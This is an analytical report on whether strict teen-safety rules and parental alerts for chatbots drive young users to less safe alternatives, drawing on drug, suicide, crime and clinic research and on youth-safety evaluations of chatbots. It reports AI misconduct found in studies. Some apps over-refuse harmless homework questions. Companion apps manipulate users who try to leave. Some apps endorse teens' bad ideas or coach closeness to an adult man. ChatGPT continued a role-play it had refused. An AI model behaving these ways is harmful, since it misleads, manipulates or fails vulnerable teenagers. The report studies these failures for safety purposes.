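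Some people do switch to another method, and limiting access helps less if an equally dangerous alternative is easy to reach. National suicide rates also have many causes, so a decline in one country doesn't prove that limiting access worked. But a restriction that people can get around can still save a life if getting around it takes longer than the impulse lasts.

### How often does crime move?

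These cases are famous partly because their results were striking, so they can't show how often restrictions backfire. The closest estimate of that rate comes from criminology. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras. The evaluations contained 574 checks for displacement. Crime had moved in 26% of them, while in 27% it had also fallen beyond the measure's target, which criminologists call a *diffusion of benefits*. For example, a burglar who doesn't know exactly which streets have new cameras may avoid the whole neighborhood.

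Figures from 13 of the studies confirm that measures tend to prevent more crime than they move elsewhere. *Hot Spots Policing and Crime Reduction* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019), a later review of 65 studies of extra policing in high-crime places, also finds that benefits spread to nearby areas more often than crime does.

*Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) has since challenged this consensus with a very large experiment in Bogotá. Working with the researchers, the city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to receive more police patrols, better city services, both or neither. Property crime appeared to move to nearby streets, and the measures probably reduced total crime by no more than 2% or 3%. However, homicides and rapes appeared to fall across the city. The researchers suggest that a police presence may deter crimes of passion more easily than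 calculated ones. Research on suicide similarly suggests that people who are stopped in one place can carry out a planned act elsewhere, but may never carry out an impulsive one.

The 26% is the share of checks that found any displacement, not the share of offenders who moved, so it can't be used to predict how many chatbot users would switch. Unlike teenagers who switch chatbots, burglars risk arrest wherever they go. Benefits could also spread among chatbot users if what a teenager learns from one chatbot keeps her from asking the next one for a fasting plan.

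### What separates the cases

The table compares the health cases by the features that seem to have mattered most. The entries are judgments based on only a few cases, and no researcher has tested these features together.

| Restriction | Demand | Main substitute | Did a delay help? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder-to-misuse OxyContin | Strong, often dependence | Heroin: close and much deadlier | Little, because the craving returns | No clear fall in overdose deaths |
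| Flavor bans | Habit, sometimes dependence | Cigarettes: fairly close and more harmful | Little for those already vaping | Probably harmful for some young adults, unclear for minors |
| Drinking age of 21 | Mostly social | Marijuana: a partial substitute, less deadly | Yes, by postponing legal drinking for years | Fewer deaths |
| Limits on means of suicide | Intense but often brief | Other means: often harder to get or less deadly | Yes, often decisively | Fewer deaths |

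Chatbots clearly resemble OxyContin in having a close substitute. OxyContin users who switched to heroin had to find a dealer and break the law more openly. Evans and colleagues found that heroin deaths rose most steeply where heroin was easiest to get, and other chatbots are easy to get everywhere.

Demand varies in strength much more among teenagers than it did among OxyContin users. Losing a companion chatbot doesn't cause the physical withdrawal that drives people dependent on opioids to find a replacement, even when the attachment is strong, so we should expect a smaller share of teenagers to switch. Teenagers with eating disorders may be more like people dependent on opioids, because the wish to lose weight comes back every day.

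Substitutes also differ in how dangerous they are. If the swimmer switches to a chatbot that also warns her against fasting, that is like switching from alcohol to marijuana, but switching to a companion that praises her for not eating is closer to switching from OxyContin to heroin.

Restricting supply also leaves the demand in place. Alpert told the American Economic Association that disrupting the supply of a single drug may not be enough, and treating the underlying demand could work better. For a chatbot, that would mean refusing the fasting plan and also helping the swimmer prepare for her race.

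The suicide research supports withholding details that could help someone act on an impulse. But a refusal by one chatbot may delay a teenager in crisis by less than a minute, so it protects her much less than a physical barrier would. The delay is longer if every major chatbot withholds the same details. It is also more useful if the reply keeps her talking and helps her reach a person, because a bare refusal leaves her alone during the few minutes when the danger may be greatest.

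## How much less safe are the alternatives?

To estimate how much less safe the alternatives are, researchers pose as teenagers, or have an AI model do so, and judge the chatbots' replies. They can't compare death records, as researchers could for heroin and OxyContin, because nobody records which chatbots were involved in a death.

### What a fair comparison would need

An ideal study would start the same young person's conversation with four kinds of chatbot: a strict service such as ChatGPT for Teens, a general chatbot without teen settings, a companion app, and an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. Each conversation would then have to develop separately, because a fixed list of questions would miss how a chatbot's reply changes what the young person says next. For example, the 15-year-old swimmer will respond differently to a chatbot that praises her willpower than to one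 that asks whether she has eaten today.

The study would also have to weigh replies by the damage they could do. Most tests report only a failure rate, the share of replies or test items that fall below a standard, and a chatbot with twice the failure rate doesn't necessarily do twice the harm. Telling the swimmer she probably has an anxiety disorder and writing her a fasting plan both count as failures, but the fasting plan is far more dangerous.

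Existing tests compare only some of the four kinds of chatbot, and none appears to track what real teenagers do after reading the replies.

### Eighteen chatbots, with and without a teen prompt

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the safety of general chatbots. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about problems such as self-harm, medication and attachment to a chatbot. The researchers turned these into 983 variants, which differ in how much the teenager reveals, whether she accepts help, and how she reacts when the chatbot sets a limit. An AI model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges, and another AI model scored the chatbots' replies on 22 safety criteria.

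Each of the 18 chatbots went through the scenarios twice, once without added instructions and once with a prompt based on OpenAI's under-18 principles. The prompt gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and told the chatbot to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people, and avoid romance and emotional dependence. It cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%.

The table shows the failure rates of 11 of the chatbots before and after adding the prompt. The figures for all criteria combine the study's counts for the three areas.

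| Chatbot | All criteria | Acute harm | Medical and therapeutic limits | Relationship with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 14% → 10% | 15% → 13% | 9% → 8% | 19% → 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 24% → 17% | 23% → 18% | 21% → 17% | 35% → 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, highest effort (Meta) | 29% → 8% | 26% → 11% | 14% → 5% | 56% → 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 32% → 14% | 27% → 11% | 44% → 28% | 25% → 2% |
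| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 38% → 29% | 31% → 27% | 41% → 37% | 51% → 20% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 43% → 20% | 44% → 27% | 39% → 19% | 48% → 5% |
| MiniMax M3 (MiniMax) | 52% → 40% | 54% → 43% | 49% → 41% | 53% → 32% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 54% → 32% | 44% → 24% | 61% → 49% | 63% → 22% |
| GLM 5.3 (Z.ai) | 61% → 41% | 51% → 37% | 70% → 51% | 64% → 35% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 61% → 31% | 53% → 30% | 71% → 44% | 66% → 14% |
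| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62% → 35% | 56% → 35% | 69% → 48% | 63% → 14% |

The choice of chatbot often matters more than the prompt. GPT-6.1 Sol without the prompt failed less often than 15 of the other 17 chatbots with it. A teenager who gets OpenAI's adult version by giving a false age may therefore lose fairly little protection. She could lose a great deal if she switches to Gemini 4 Argon and Google's app doesn't treat her as a teenager. Moving from Gemini 4 Argon with the prompt to GPT-6.1 Sol without it would cut the failure rate from 31% to 14%, so the harm gap can be negative.

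If we treat failure rates as a rough substitute for harm, we can put measured values into the break-even formula. The prompt lowers GPT-6.1 Sol's failure rate from 14% to 10%. That gain disappears if about 8% of users switch to Gemini 4 Argon without the prompt, or if about 19% switch to Claude Opus 5.5 without it. These shares are low because GPT-6.1 Sol was already fairly safe, so the prompt could improve it only a little.

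The prompt worked much better on some topics than others. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, and failures on helping with substance misuse fell from 56% to 22%, but many replies improved only from a fail to a partial pass. Chatbots missed indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases with or without the prompt, and failures after recent self-harm stayed close to 75%. On these last two topics, a teenager who leaves a strict version for a lenient one may be only slightly less safe, because both versions often fail.

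*Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026) found a related weakness in six models. Replies unsuitable for a child were 14.7 to 80 percentage points more common when a teenager's request had no obvious signs of danger.

When the simulated teenager pushed back against a limit, failures on substance misuse rose by about 12 points without the prompt and 4 points with it. Failures on mental health diagnoses rose by about 12 points without the prompt and 10 points with it. A chatbot that gives in to a determined teenager may keep her from switching, but only by providing the response she would have looked for elsewhere.

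Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any variant, so their rates are closer to a worst case than to an average conversation. The AI judge matched the clinicians' majority view on 91% of decisions, but most of these were about whether a criterion applied, so we can't tell much from this figure about how well it graded the replies. The wide spread between chatbots is still probably real, since *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau et al., 2026) found failure rates from 2% to 58% among seven leading models on a different set of child-safety risks.

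### How well does ChatGPT for Teens work?

Mock and colleagues tested models through developer interfaces, without all the filters, alerts and age checks of a finished app. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, covers the ChatGPT app. The institute ran more than 4,000 prompts on test accounts, about half before the teen version launched and half after.

The most important content limits held. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play both before and after the launch, and the teen version generally gave no self-harm methods or plans for restricting food. When a tester posing as a 13-year-old with disordered eating asked for a minimum number of calories, it declined and repeatedly told her to talk to her mother and see a pediatrician. The swimmer would probably get a similar answer. These results look much better than those of an earlier test described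 in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, in which 44% of replies to a fictional 13-year-old struggling with self-harm contained harmful content.

Crisis support was weaker. Psychiatrists had identified 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource:

| Share of replies that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
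| Gave a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged her to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Before the launch, nearly all these replies contained a question, usually to check whether the teenager was safe. Afterwards, only 13% did. Replies also became about half as long but harder to read, with their reading level rising from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade.

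Other protections failed more clearly. ChatGPT said it wouldn't role-play a scene with a gun, then continued the scene in the next sentence. It still talked like a friend, and when a tester mentioned that her friends thought she used it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." With Study Mode off, it also completed all 80 homework assignments, usually after suggesting that the student turn Study Mode on. This is bad for learning, but it gives a student who wants a finished essay little reason to switch.

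Parental alerts were unreliable. Testers linked more than a dozen new accounts to parents and openly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for between five minutes and an hour, but no parent received an alert. Four alerts arrived in the broader tests, which lasted weeks. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after the launch came within an hour.

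OpenAI disputes these results. It told the Associated Press that most of the alert testing may have ended before parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). OpenAI told the institute that the controls take about three hours to become fully active after accounts are linked. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than that and stood by its conclusion. It doesn't say how many accounts, so we can't calculate how often a fully active system misses a crisis. But a parent who links an account on the evening of a crisis would have no working alert for the first few hours. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates.

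Age prediction also failed the institute's test. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, mentioning middle school and stating that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never moved the accounts to the teen version, so a false birthdate may currently work for at least a week. Fowler (2026) argues in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that OpenAI must identify teenagers much faster or check ages before giving access.

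The before-and-after figures can't show what the new settings caused, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. Both rounds also used teen accounts, so the figures don't measure what a teenager loses by getting the adult version.

These failures narrow the harm gap, because a teenager who leaves gives up less protection than the product's name suggests. But the narrower gap doesn't make a strict rule less likely to backfire, because the rule also prevents less harm. With the earlier invented values, raising harm under the strict rule from 1 to 2 shrinks the harm gap from 7 to 6 and lowers the break-even share from 29% to 17%.

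### Companion apps in an emergency

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct comparison of companion apps with general chatbots. One researcher posed as a teenager facing suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or substance use, in separate conversations with each of 15 companion apps and 10 general chatbots. Two pediatricians rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had written the replies.

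General chatbots responded appropriately 83% of the time, compared with 22% for companion apps. They referred the teenager to a specific source of help in 73% of conversations, while companion apps did so in 11%. Companion apps also did worse on empathy, at 42% against 93%, even though they sell emotional connection.

The sample was small, and the general chatbots weren't made for teenagers. The tests also date from 2025, so newer versions may do better or worse. Still, a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

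Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, asked 10 chatbots to endorse six bad ideas from fictional teenagers, such as dropping out of school or dating a 24-year-old teacher. The two companion apps, Nomi and Replika, endorsed more than half of the ideas, while the other eight chatbots endorsed a quarter. The figure for companion apps is based on only 12 replies. Both apps had asked users to confirm that they were adults, but carried on when the user gave a much younger age.

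Common Sense Media and Stanford researchers tested Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companions (*AI Companions Decoded*, 2025). The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Social AI Companions* reports that testers easily got sexual role-play, even with Character.AI's teen protections on. When testers said that friends were worried about their use, the companions discouraged them from listening. ChatGPT's reply to the same worry also leaned toward discouraging them, but more mildly.

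Familiar apps can be poor alternatives too. KORA, a project that tests AI products for child safety, had an AI model play a child in 1,144 conversations with 11 apps popular among children. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* reports that 47% of the conversations failed and that school apps did better than companions and assistants. Seven of the 11 apps coached a child on getting closer to a man in his twenties. Meta AI gave a teenager with anorexia a hotline number that had been disconnected since 2023.

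Some smaller companion apps had few safeguards. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* covers Chai, Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi from July to September 2025. None had robust age checks. Chai, Chub AI and Nomi didn't direct users to support when their prompts indicated self-harm, and Chub AI and Nomi had no dedicated safety staff.

In a 2026 survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 by eSafety, the Australian regulator, 5% had ever used Character.AI. Only 0.4%, or roughly 10,000 Australian children, had used Chub AI, and 0.3%, or roughly 7,500, had used Nomi. The least protected services therefore reached few children, though those children may be the ones most at risk. The alternatives can also change under regulatory pressure. eSafety reports that after its notices, Chub AI withdrew from Australia and Chai began charging for chat.

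### When a teenager tries to say goodbye

Companion apps may also do harm by prolonging conversations. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had an AI model chat briefly with six popular apps and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation. Those replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, hinted at something they would miss, or role-played holding them back.

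The manipulation rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is designed for wellbeing and never used manipulation, so companion apps can work without it.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. Participants stayed another 16 seconds on average after a neutral reply, and 98 seconds if the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them. Curiosity and anger explained the extra engagement, while enjoyment did not.

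These tactics clearly work, but an extra 82 seconds is only about 9% of a 15-minute conversation. That alone would raise harm on a companion app only slightly. The effect could be larger for a lonely 14-year-old who has talked to the same character for months, or smaller if manipulation eventually drives users away. In another experiment, the manipulation made adults more inclined to quit. None of the experiments included teenagers.

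### Privacy is a separate harm

A chatbot can give a teenager excellent advice and still expose what she told it, a risk that failure rates for replies don't measure. Ten of the 11 apps that KORA tested accepted a child's full name, home address and school routine without a warning. In a Common Sense Media survey, 24% of teenagers who used AI companions said they had shared personal or private information with one.

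Some developers of small companion sites read users' chats, but using a larger company's chatbot doesn't guarantee privacy either. A Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised a tester that anything she shared would stay between them, according to a filing by state attorneys general quoted in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026). The company later offered users' private conversations for sale or license in its bankruptcy. The sale agreement excludes data from under-18s' accounts, but this might not protect a teenager whom the company had recorded as an adult.

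ChatGPT for Teens has less of an advantage on privacy than on content. OpenAI trains its models on teenagers' conversations, as it does on adults', unless the teenager or a parent opts out. ChatGPT is probably still much more private than an app run by one person with no security staff, but nobody has measured the difference. An open-weight model on a home computer could be the most private option, since the conversation doesn't have to leave the machine.

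### Open-weight models

Researchers have tested open-weight models on youth safety, but mainly with their built-in safeguards in place. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 in scenarios written for Chinese adolescents and found serious failures even in the best performers. Without the teen prompt in *SAFE-Teen*, models from companies known for open-weight releases, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, failed less often than Google's Gemini models. Being open-weight therefore doesn't by itself make a model less safe for a teenager.

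The worrying case is a model whose safeguards someone has removed. No one appears to have published a youth safety test of such models. One would probably write the swimmer a fasting plan, since the safeguards were meant to make it refuse harmful requests. But it might not flatter her or try to keep her talking, as some AI companions do, so we can't assume it is worse in every respect.

Nobody appears to have counted how many minors use these models, either. Running one at home takes a suitable computer and some skill, so probably few minors do. Far more teenagers may use an open-weight model without knowing it, because small companion services can build on one. Surveys that ask only which apps teenagers use would miss this.

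### The harm gap by destination

The baseline for the table is ChatGPT for Teens or a similarly strict service. The last column is a judgment about serious topics such as self-harm and eating disorders. For algebra homework, the safety gap is likely to be small for almost all the alternatives.

| Where the teenager goes | What researchers have measured | What they haven't measured | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
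| Adult version of the same chatbot | Without a teen prompt, failure rates rise from 10% to 14% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 17% to 24% for GPT-5.6 Luna | The finished teen and adult apps side by side | Probably small on ChatGPT, larger on chatbots that rely more on the prompt |
| Another general chatbot without teen settings | Failure rates from 14% to 62%, depending on the chatbot | The finished apps with all their filters, and weeks of use | Small to large |
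| Companion app | Appropriate replies in 22% of emergencies, against 83% for general chatbots; manipulation in 37.4% of replies to goodbyes | A direct comparison with ChatGPT for Teens, most of the smallest apps, and effects on teenagers over time | Large in emergencies, unknown for everyday conversation |
| Open-weight model with safeguards removed | Only models with safeguards in place | Youth safety, number of minors using them, and effects on those minors | Unknown, but probably large for dangerous requests |

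## Do monitoring and parental alerts push young people out of sight?

A teenager may also leave a chatbot, even one that answers all her questions well, because somebody might find out what she asked. Suppose the 15-year-old swimmer gets a useful answer about fasting, but her mother then receives an alert about it. The swimmer now has a reason to ask her next question somewhere unmonitored. If enough teenagers respond this way, monitoring will miss many of the conversations it is meant to catch.

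### Who can see a conversation

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* describes how ChatGPT alerts parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's. Software looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of specially trained people reviews what it finds. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parents have opted out. A teenager in crisis may therefore lose some privacy to a stranger at OpenAI and then to her parents.

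In July 2026, OpenAI also began alerting parents with a linked account if their child has broken its rules on violence, as Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*.

Schools use separate software that can record when students log in, show a teacher their screens in real time and flag searches about topics such as self-harm, according to *Student Activity Monitoring Software* (2021), a report by CDT. Unlike a web filter, the software may let a student read a page and then alert an adult. In *Hand in Hand*, a 2025 survey by Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 89% of teachers and 87% of high school students said their school monitored students' online activity, but only half of parents said so.

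### An audit of ChatGPT's alerts

In January 2026, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published an audit of ChatGPT's parental controls, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*. They tested the controls on seven topics: physical harm, pornography, privacy violations, health advice, fraud, hate speech and malware.

An AI model wrote questions in the voice of children of different ages. Software then reworded each question up to 15 times, stopping early if ChatGPT gave an inappropriate reply. In the second phase, trained testers used a child's account to enter selected questions in the ordinary ChatGPT app, and watched the linked parent account's inbox. Another AI model judged the replies, and people checked all those it marked as inappropriate and a tenth of the rest.

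Physical harm led to alerts most often. Pornography and some health questions led to them intermittently, and the other four topics never did. In one example, the testers started with a question from a teenager who had felt sad for weeks, didn't want to tell her parents and wanted to know which pills might help. A reworded version produced no warning on the child's screen, but the parent received an alert 12 minutes later. A real teenager might not have known about the alert until her parent responded to it.

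ChatGPT also refused many harmless educational questions, such as those about anatomy homework, historical texts that quote slurs, and how to avoid being hacked. Parents weren't told about these refusals, so they had no reason to adjust the settings. A student who can't get help with her biology homework may open another chatbot, and her parents won't be able to tell from the lack of alerts that she has switched.

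Ersoz and colleagues recommend alerting parents about more topics, or at least giving them the choice, and sending them regular summaries that include harmless questions ChatGPT refused. The summaries would expose over-refusal, but they could also reveal to a parent that a 14-year-old had asked about contraception. OpenAI could find most of these errors by reviewing refusals itself. The missing alerts are less clearly a fault than the refusals. A parent might want to know that a child is trying to find out where a classmate lives, but a child whose every question about hacking triggered an alert would learn to ask elsewhere.

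The audit can't show how often real children would set off an alert, because an AI model wrote the questions and no child specialist checked them. A missing alert could also be due to a delivery problem rather than OpenAI's policy. The tests took place before ChatGPT for Teens launched, so the current system may behave differently.

### What teenagers will tell a doctor

Nobody appears to have run a randomized experiment on whether alerts change what teenagers tell a chatbot. The best causal evidence comes from health care, where doctors also have to decide what to tell parents.

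*Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (Ford et al., 1997) randomly assigned 562 students at three Californian high schools to hear one of three recordings of a visit to a doctor. One doctor promised complete confidentiality, another promised confidentiality with limits, and the third didn't mention confidentiality.

Of the students who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to talk about sensitive matters such as sexuality, drugs and mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard none. The effect on future visits was larger. Of the students who heard a promise, 67% said they would return to this doctor, compared with 53% of those who didn't.

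After the complete promise, 72% would return, compared with 62% after the limited one, which admitted that there are exceptions. The limited promise still did 9 percentage points better than saying nothing, though that difference could be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 10 points either way. Even so, the trial gives a provider no reason to think that keeping quiet about its alerts will make teenagers more open.

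The students were reacting to a recording, and a questionnaire can't show what they would do when they were ill. Surveys of young patients have the same weakness, but they involve people with a real need for care. In 1999, Reddy and colleagues asked 950 girls under 18 at all 33 Planned Parenthood family planning clinics in Wisconsin what they would do if the clinic had to tell their parents that they were seeking prescription contraceptives. *Effect of mandatory parental notification on adolescent girls' use of sexual health* (2002) reports that 59% said they would stop using the clinics' sexual health services, give up some of them, or delay tests or treatment for sexually transmitted infections. The ACLU's *Preventing Teenagers from Getting Contraceptives Unless They Tell a Parent*, which argues against such rules, divides that figure into 47% who would stop using all the services and 12%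 who would delay or give up some.

Some girls would also have avoided services that the rule didn't cover. Eleven percent would have delayed or given up tests or treatment for infections, although they were told in the survey that clinics would notify parents only about contraceptives. An alert rule limited to suicide risk could similarly discourage a teenager from asking an AI about an abusive boyfriend.

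In a survey of 1,295 high school students, *Confidentiality in health care*, 25% said they would go without care in some situations if their parents might find out. Among students with a regular source of care, 86% would see their usual doctor about a physical illness, but only 57% would do so with a private question about pregnancy, AIDS or drugs. Teenagers could split their chatbot use in the same way, using ChatGPT for algebra and another service for private questions. OpenAI would still see an active account and might conclude that its parental alerts had driven nobody away.

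In the year after Connecticut stopped requiring a parent's consent for minors' HIV tests in October 1992, minors' visits to testing sites rose by 44% and the number of tests they took rose by 104%, according to *Confidential Reproductive Health Services for Minors* (Jones and Boonstra, 2004). Testing fell among 18- to 22-year-olds, whom the change didn't affect, so a general rise in demand doesn't explain the increase. But needing a parent's consent is a higher barrier than a possible alert, and HIV carried an unusual stigma.

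In a later survey of minors at 79 clinics nationwide, described by the Guttmacher Institute, 59% said they would still come for prescription contraceptives if the law required the clinic to tell their parents, and only 7% said they would stop having sex. The best predictor of whether a girl would keep coming was whether her parents already knew about her visits. Parental alerts may therefore deter few teenagers who confide in their parents but many who don't, even though those who don't probably have more that their parents don't know about.

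### Students who know the school is watching

School monitoring is closer to chatbot alerts because it also covers what students type. In CDT's 2021 survey, 58% of students whose schools monitored them agreed that they didn't share their true thoughts or ideas online because of monitoring. In its 2022 survey, *Hidden Harms*, 48% agreed. The share who were more careful about what they searched for hardly changed, from 80% to 78%.

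Schools want some of this caution, such as a student deciding not to search for pornography in class. The surveys don't separate this kind of caution from that of a student who is afraid to look up depression. They also have no comparison group, and students may hold back online for reasons other than monitoring. But in 2022, 60% of students with learning differences said they withheld their thoughts, compared with 45% of other students, so the effect may be strongest among those who already need more support.

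There is less evidence that students switch to personal devices. In the 2022 survey, 29% of students said they used workarounds to avoid monitoring at school, while 41% of parents thought their child did. The question gave several examples of workarounds, including using a personal device instead of a school one, so the share who switched devices could be anywhere up to 29%.

Laird and colleagues found that 31% of students who chat with AI for personal reasons do so on a device or program that their school provides. The rest may not want the school to see their chats, or they may just find their phones more convenient. Switching to a personal device doesn't always avoid monitoring. In the same survey, 29% of teachers at schools with monitoring said that it extended to students' personal devices.

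Students seem to care a great deal about whether monitoring is limited to school hours. In 2022, 63% were comfortable with it during those hours, but only 30% were comfortable with it all the time.

### What parents don't see

Parents who check their child's phone may still misjudge what the child uses a chatbot for. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,489 posts from Reddit communities for teenagers with 139 from communities for parents, all about young people's use of AI for companionship or emotional support.

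| Subject of the post | Teenagers' communities | Parents' communities |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |

Berkane and colleagues attribute the pattern to what parents can notice. Chatting until two in the morning leaves signs outside the conversation, and an explicit message stands out to anyone who reads it. But a conversation about a quarrel with a friend looks ordinary, so parents may overlook how much their child relies on the chatbot for comfort.

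That explanation is plausible, but the posts can't confirm it. A parent who knows that a chatbot comforts her son may see no reason to ask Reddit for advice, while one who finds sexual messages probably will. There are also few posts from parents, and they cover children of all ages.

The posts are more useful for showing how parents respond. Parents described limiting access in 39% of their posts and supervising use, mostly by reading chats, in 37%. Some deleted an app as soon as they found it. A teenager who expects this will see an alert as a threat to her access to the chatbot as well as to her privacy. One parent had already noticed that her daughter was deleting conversations. Parents described talking to their child about rules or risks in only 32% of the posts, although talking is the most likely way to learn about use that leaves no trace.

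### Some teenagers want an adult to know

The strongest argument for alerts is that a child in danger may have told only a chatbot. In Laird and colleagues' survey, reported by CDT, 38% of students said it was easier to talk to AI than to their parents. If such a teenager tells ChatGPT that she plans to hurt herself tonight, keeping it completely secret could lead to her death. A parent, unlike a chatbot, can stay with her and get her to a doctor.

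In CDT's 2022 survey, 66% of students were comfortable with schools monitoring for signs of a mental health crisis. When asked whom the school should tell about a crisis, with more than one answer allowed, 59% chose a parent, 59% a school counselor, and only 14% the police. But if monitoring revealed that a student might be LGBTQ, only about one in ten thought the school should tell a parent, and 53% thought it should tell nobody.

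A third of students at monitored schools said that they or someone they knew had heard from a counselor, teacher or other adult because the software had flagged a mental health concern. CDT didn't measure whether the contact helped, or how many students in danger the software missed. Among teachers, 78% reported that monitoring had caught students breaking rules, while 54% reported that it had led to a referral to a counselor or similar professional. Students who see monitoring used mainly for discipline have good reason to hide their activity from it.

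Parents seem to want notification despite its drawbacks. Hollander's *Many Parents of Teenagers Think Parental Involvement Laws Will Increase Risks* reports that in a 2002 survey in Minnesota and Wisconsin, 55% of parents supported laws that would notify parents about contraceptives, yet 96% expected such laws to have some harmful effect.

### Missed alerts and hidden conversations

A provider can catch more emergencies by sending alerts on weaker evidence, but it will also send more false alarms. OpenAI accepts some false alarms because it prefers to alert parents, according to HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025).

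Because acute danger is rare, even accurate software produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 teenagers are in acute danger in a given month, and that the software flags 80% of them and 2% of the others. It flags 40 teenagers who are in danger and 199 who are not, so about five in six flags are wrong. Human reviewers can remove many of these errors before any alert reaches a parent, but they will also dismiss some real emergencies.

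False alarms matter because teenagers learn from them. A girl whose mother confronts her over a line from a short story may stop writing anything personal, and so may the friends she tells. An alert can help only if the teenager still confides in the chatbot and the system recognizes the danger:

Share reached = share who still confide × share of those the system detects

The table applies this to 100 teenagers in danger, using invented values.

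| Alert rule | Still confide | Detected | Reached by an alert | No longer confide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 80 | 0% | 0 | 20 |
| Narrow and announced | 70 | 60% | 42 | 30 |
| Broad | 40 | 90% | 36 | 60 |

The broad rule detects a larger share of the remaining conversations but reaches fewer teenagers. It would reach more than the narrow rule if at least 47 of the 100 still confided. Even then, it could do more harm overall, because teenagers who stop confiding in this chatbot also lose its safer replies and may turn to a companion app instead.

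An unreliable alert can be worse than the table shows or a parent would expect. If the narrow rule detected only 10% of the emergencies, it would reach seven teenagers, but 10 more would have stopped confiding than with no alerts. This is a realistic concern because the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of ChatGPT for Teens found missed alerts. If its alerts are that unreliable, OpenAI would do better to fix them than to add topics.

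### A narrow rule that teenagers know about

No study has tested a complete alert rule for chatbots. The evidence from clinics and schools suggests one along these lines:

- The provider alerts an adult only if a teenager appears to be in danger of serious harm soon. The swimmer's question about fasting before a race wouldn't qualify, but it would if she said she hadn't eaten for four days and kept fainting.
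- It explains the rule before the first conversation, in a few plain sentences with examples of what it will not report. *A Matter of Trust*, a review of confidentiality in young people's mental health care, found that even brief conversations about confidentiality seem to make adolescents more willing to disclose sensitive topics.
- A trained person checks the conversation before an alert goes out, quickly enough for the alert to be of use.
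- The alert says that the teenager may be in danger and how a parent can help, without quoting her. The chatbot tells her about it too, and offers to help her start the conversation, unless telling her would increase the danger.
- If the danger may come from a parent, the provider connects her to a crisis service instead. California's law already allows this.
- Sexual orientation, contraception and ordinary sadness never lead to an alert on their own. In CDT's 2022 survey, 13% of students at monitored schools said that monitoring had revealed their own or an acquaintance's LGBTQ identity without consent.
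- Messages about broken rules stay separate from safety alerts, so that a teenager in crisis doesn't expect punishment.

The main objection to telling teenagers the rule is that some will avoid writing anything that would trigger an alert. The closest available estimate of how many is the 10-point difference between the two promises in Ford and colleagues' trial. Keeping the rule secret prevents this only until the first alert, after which the teenager may also feel deceived.

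It will also be hard to convince teenagers that parents will be alerted only in emergencies. Jones and Boonstra describe a small study in which high school students heard a statement promising confidentiality with limits, and 62% still believed that a doctor would tell parents about a sexually transmitted infection. If an AI provider promises to report only emergencies and then alerts a mother because her daughter asked about contraception, it will confirm that suspicion for everyone the daughter tells.

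## How strict should a provider be, and how would it learn that it is wrong?

Refusals, alerts and bans protect only the teenagers they don't drive away. Nobody has measured how many minors leave or what they find elsewhere, so a provider deciding how strict to be has to guess both. It can still use the break-even formula to calculate how dangerous the alternatives would have to be before a stricter rule did more harm than good.

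### Two illustrations

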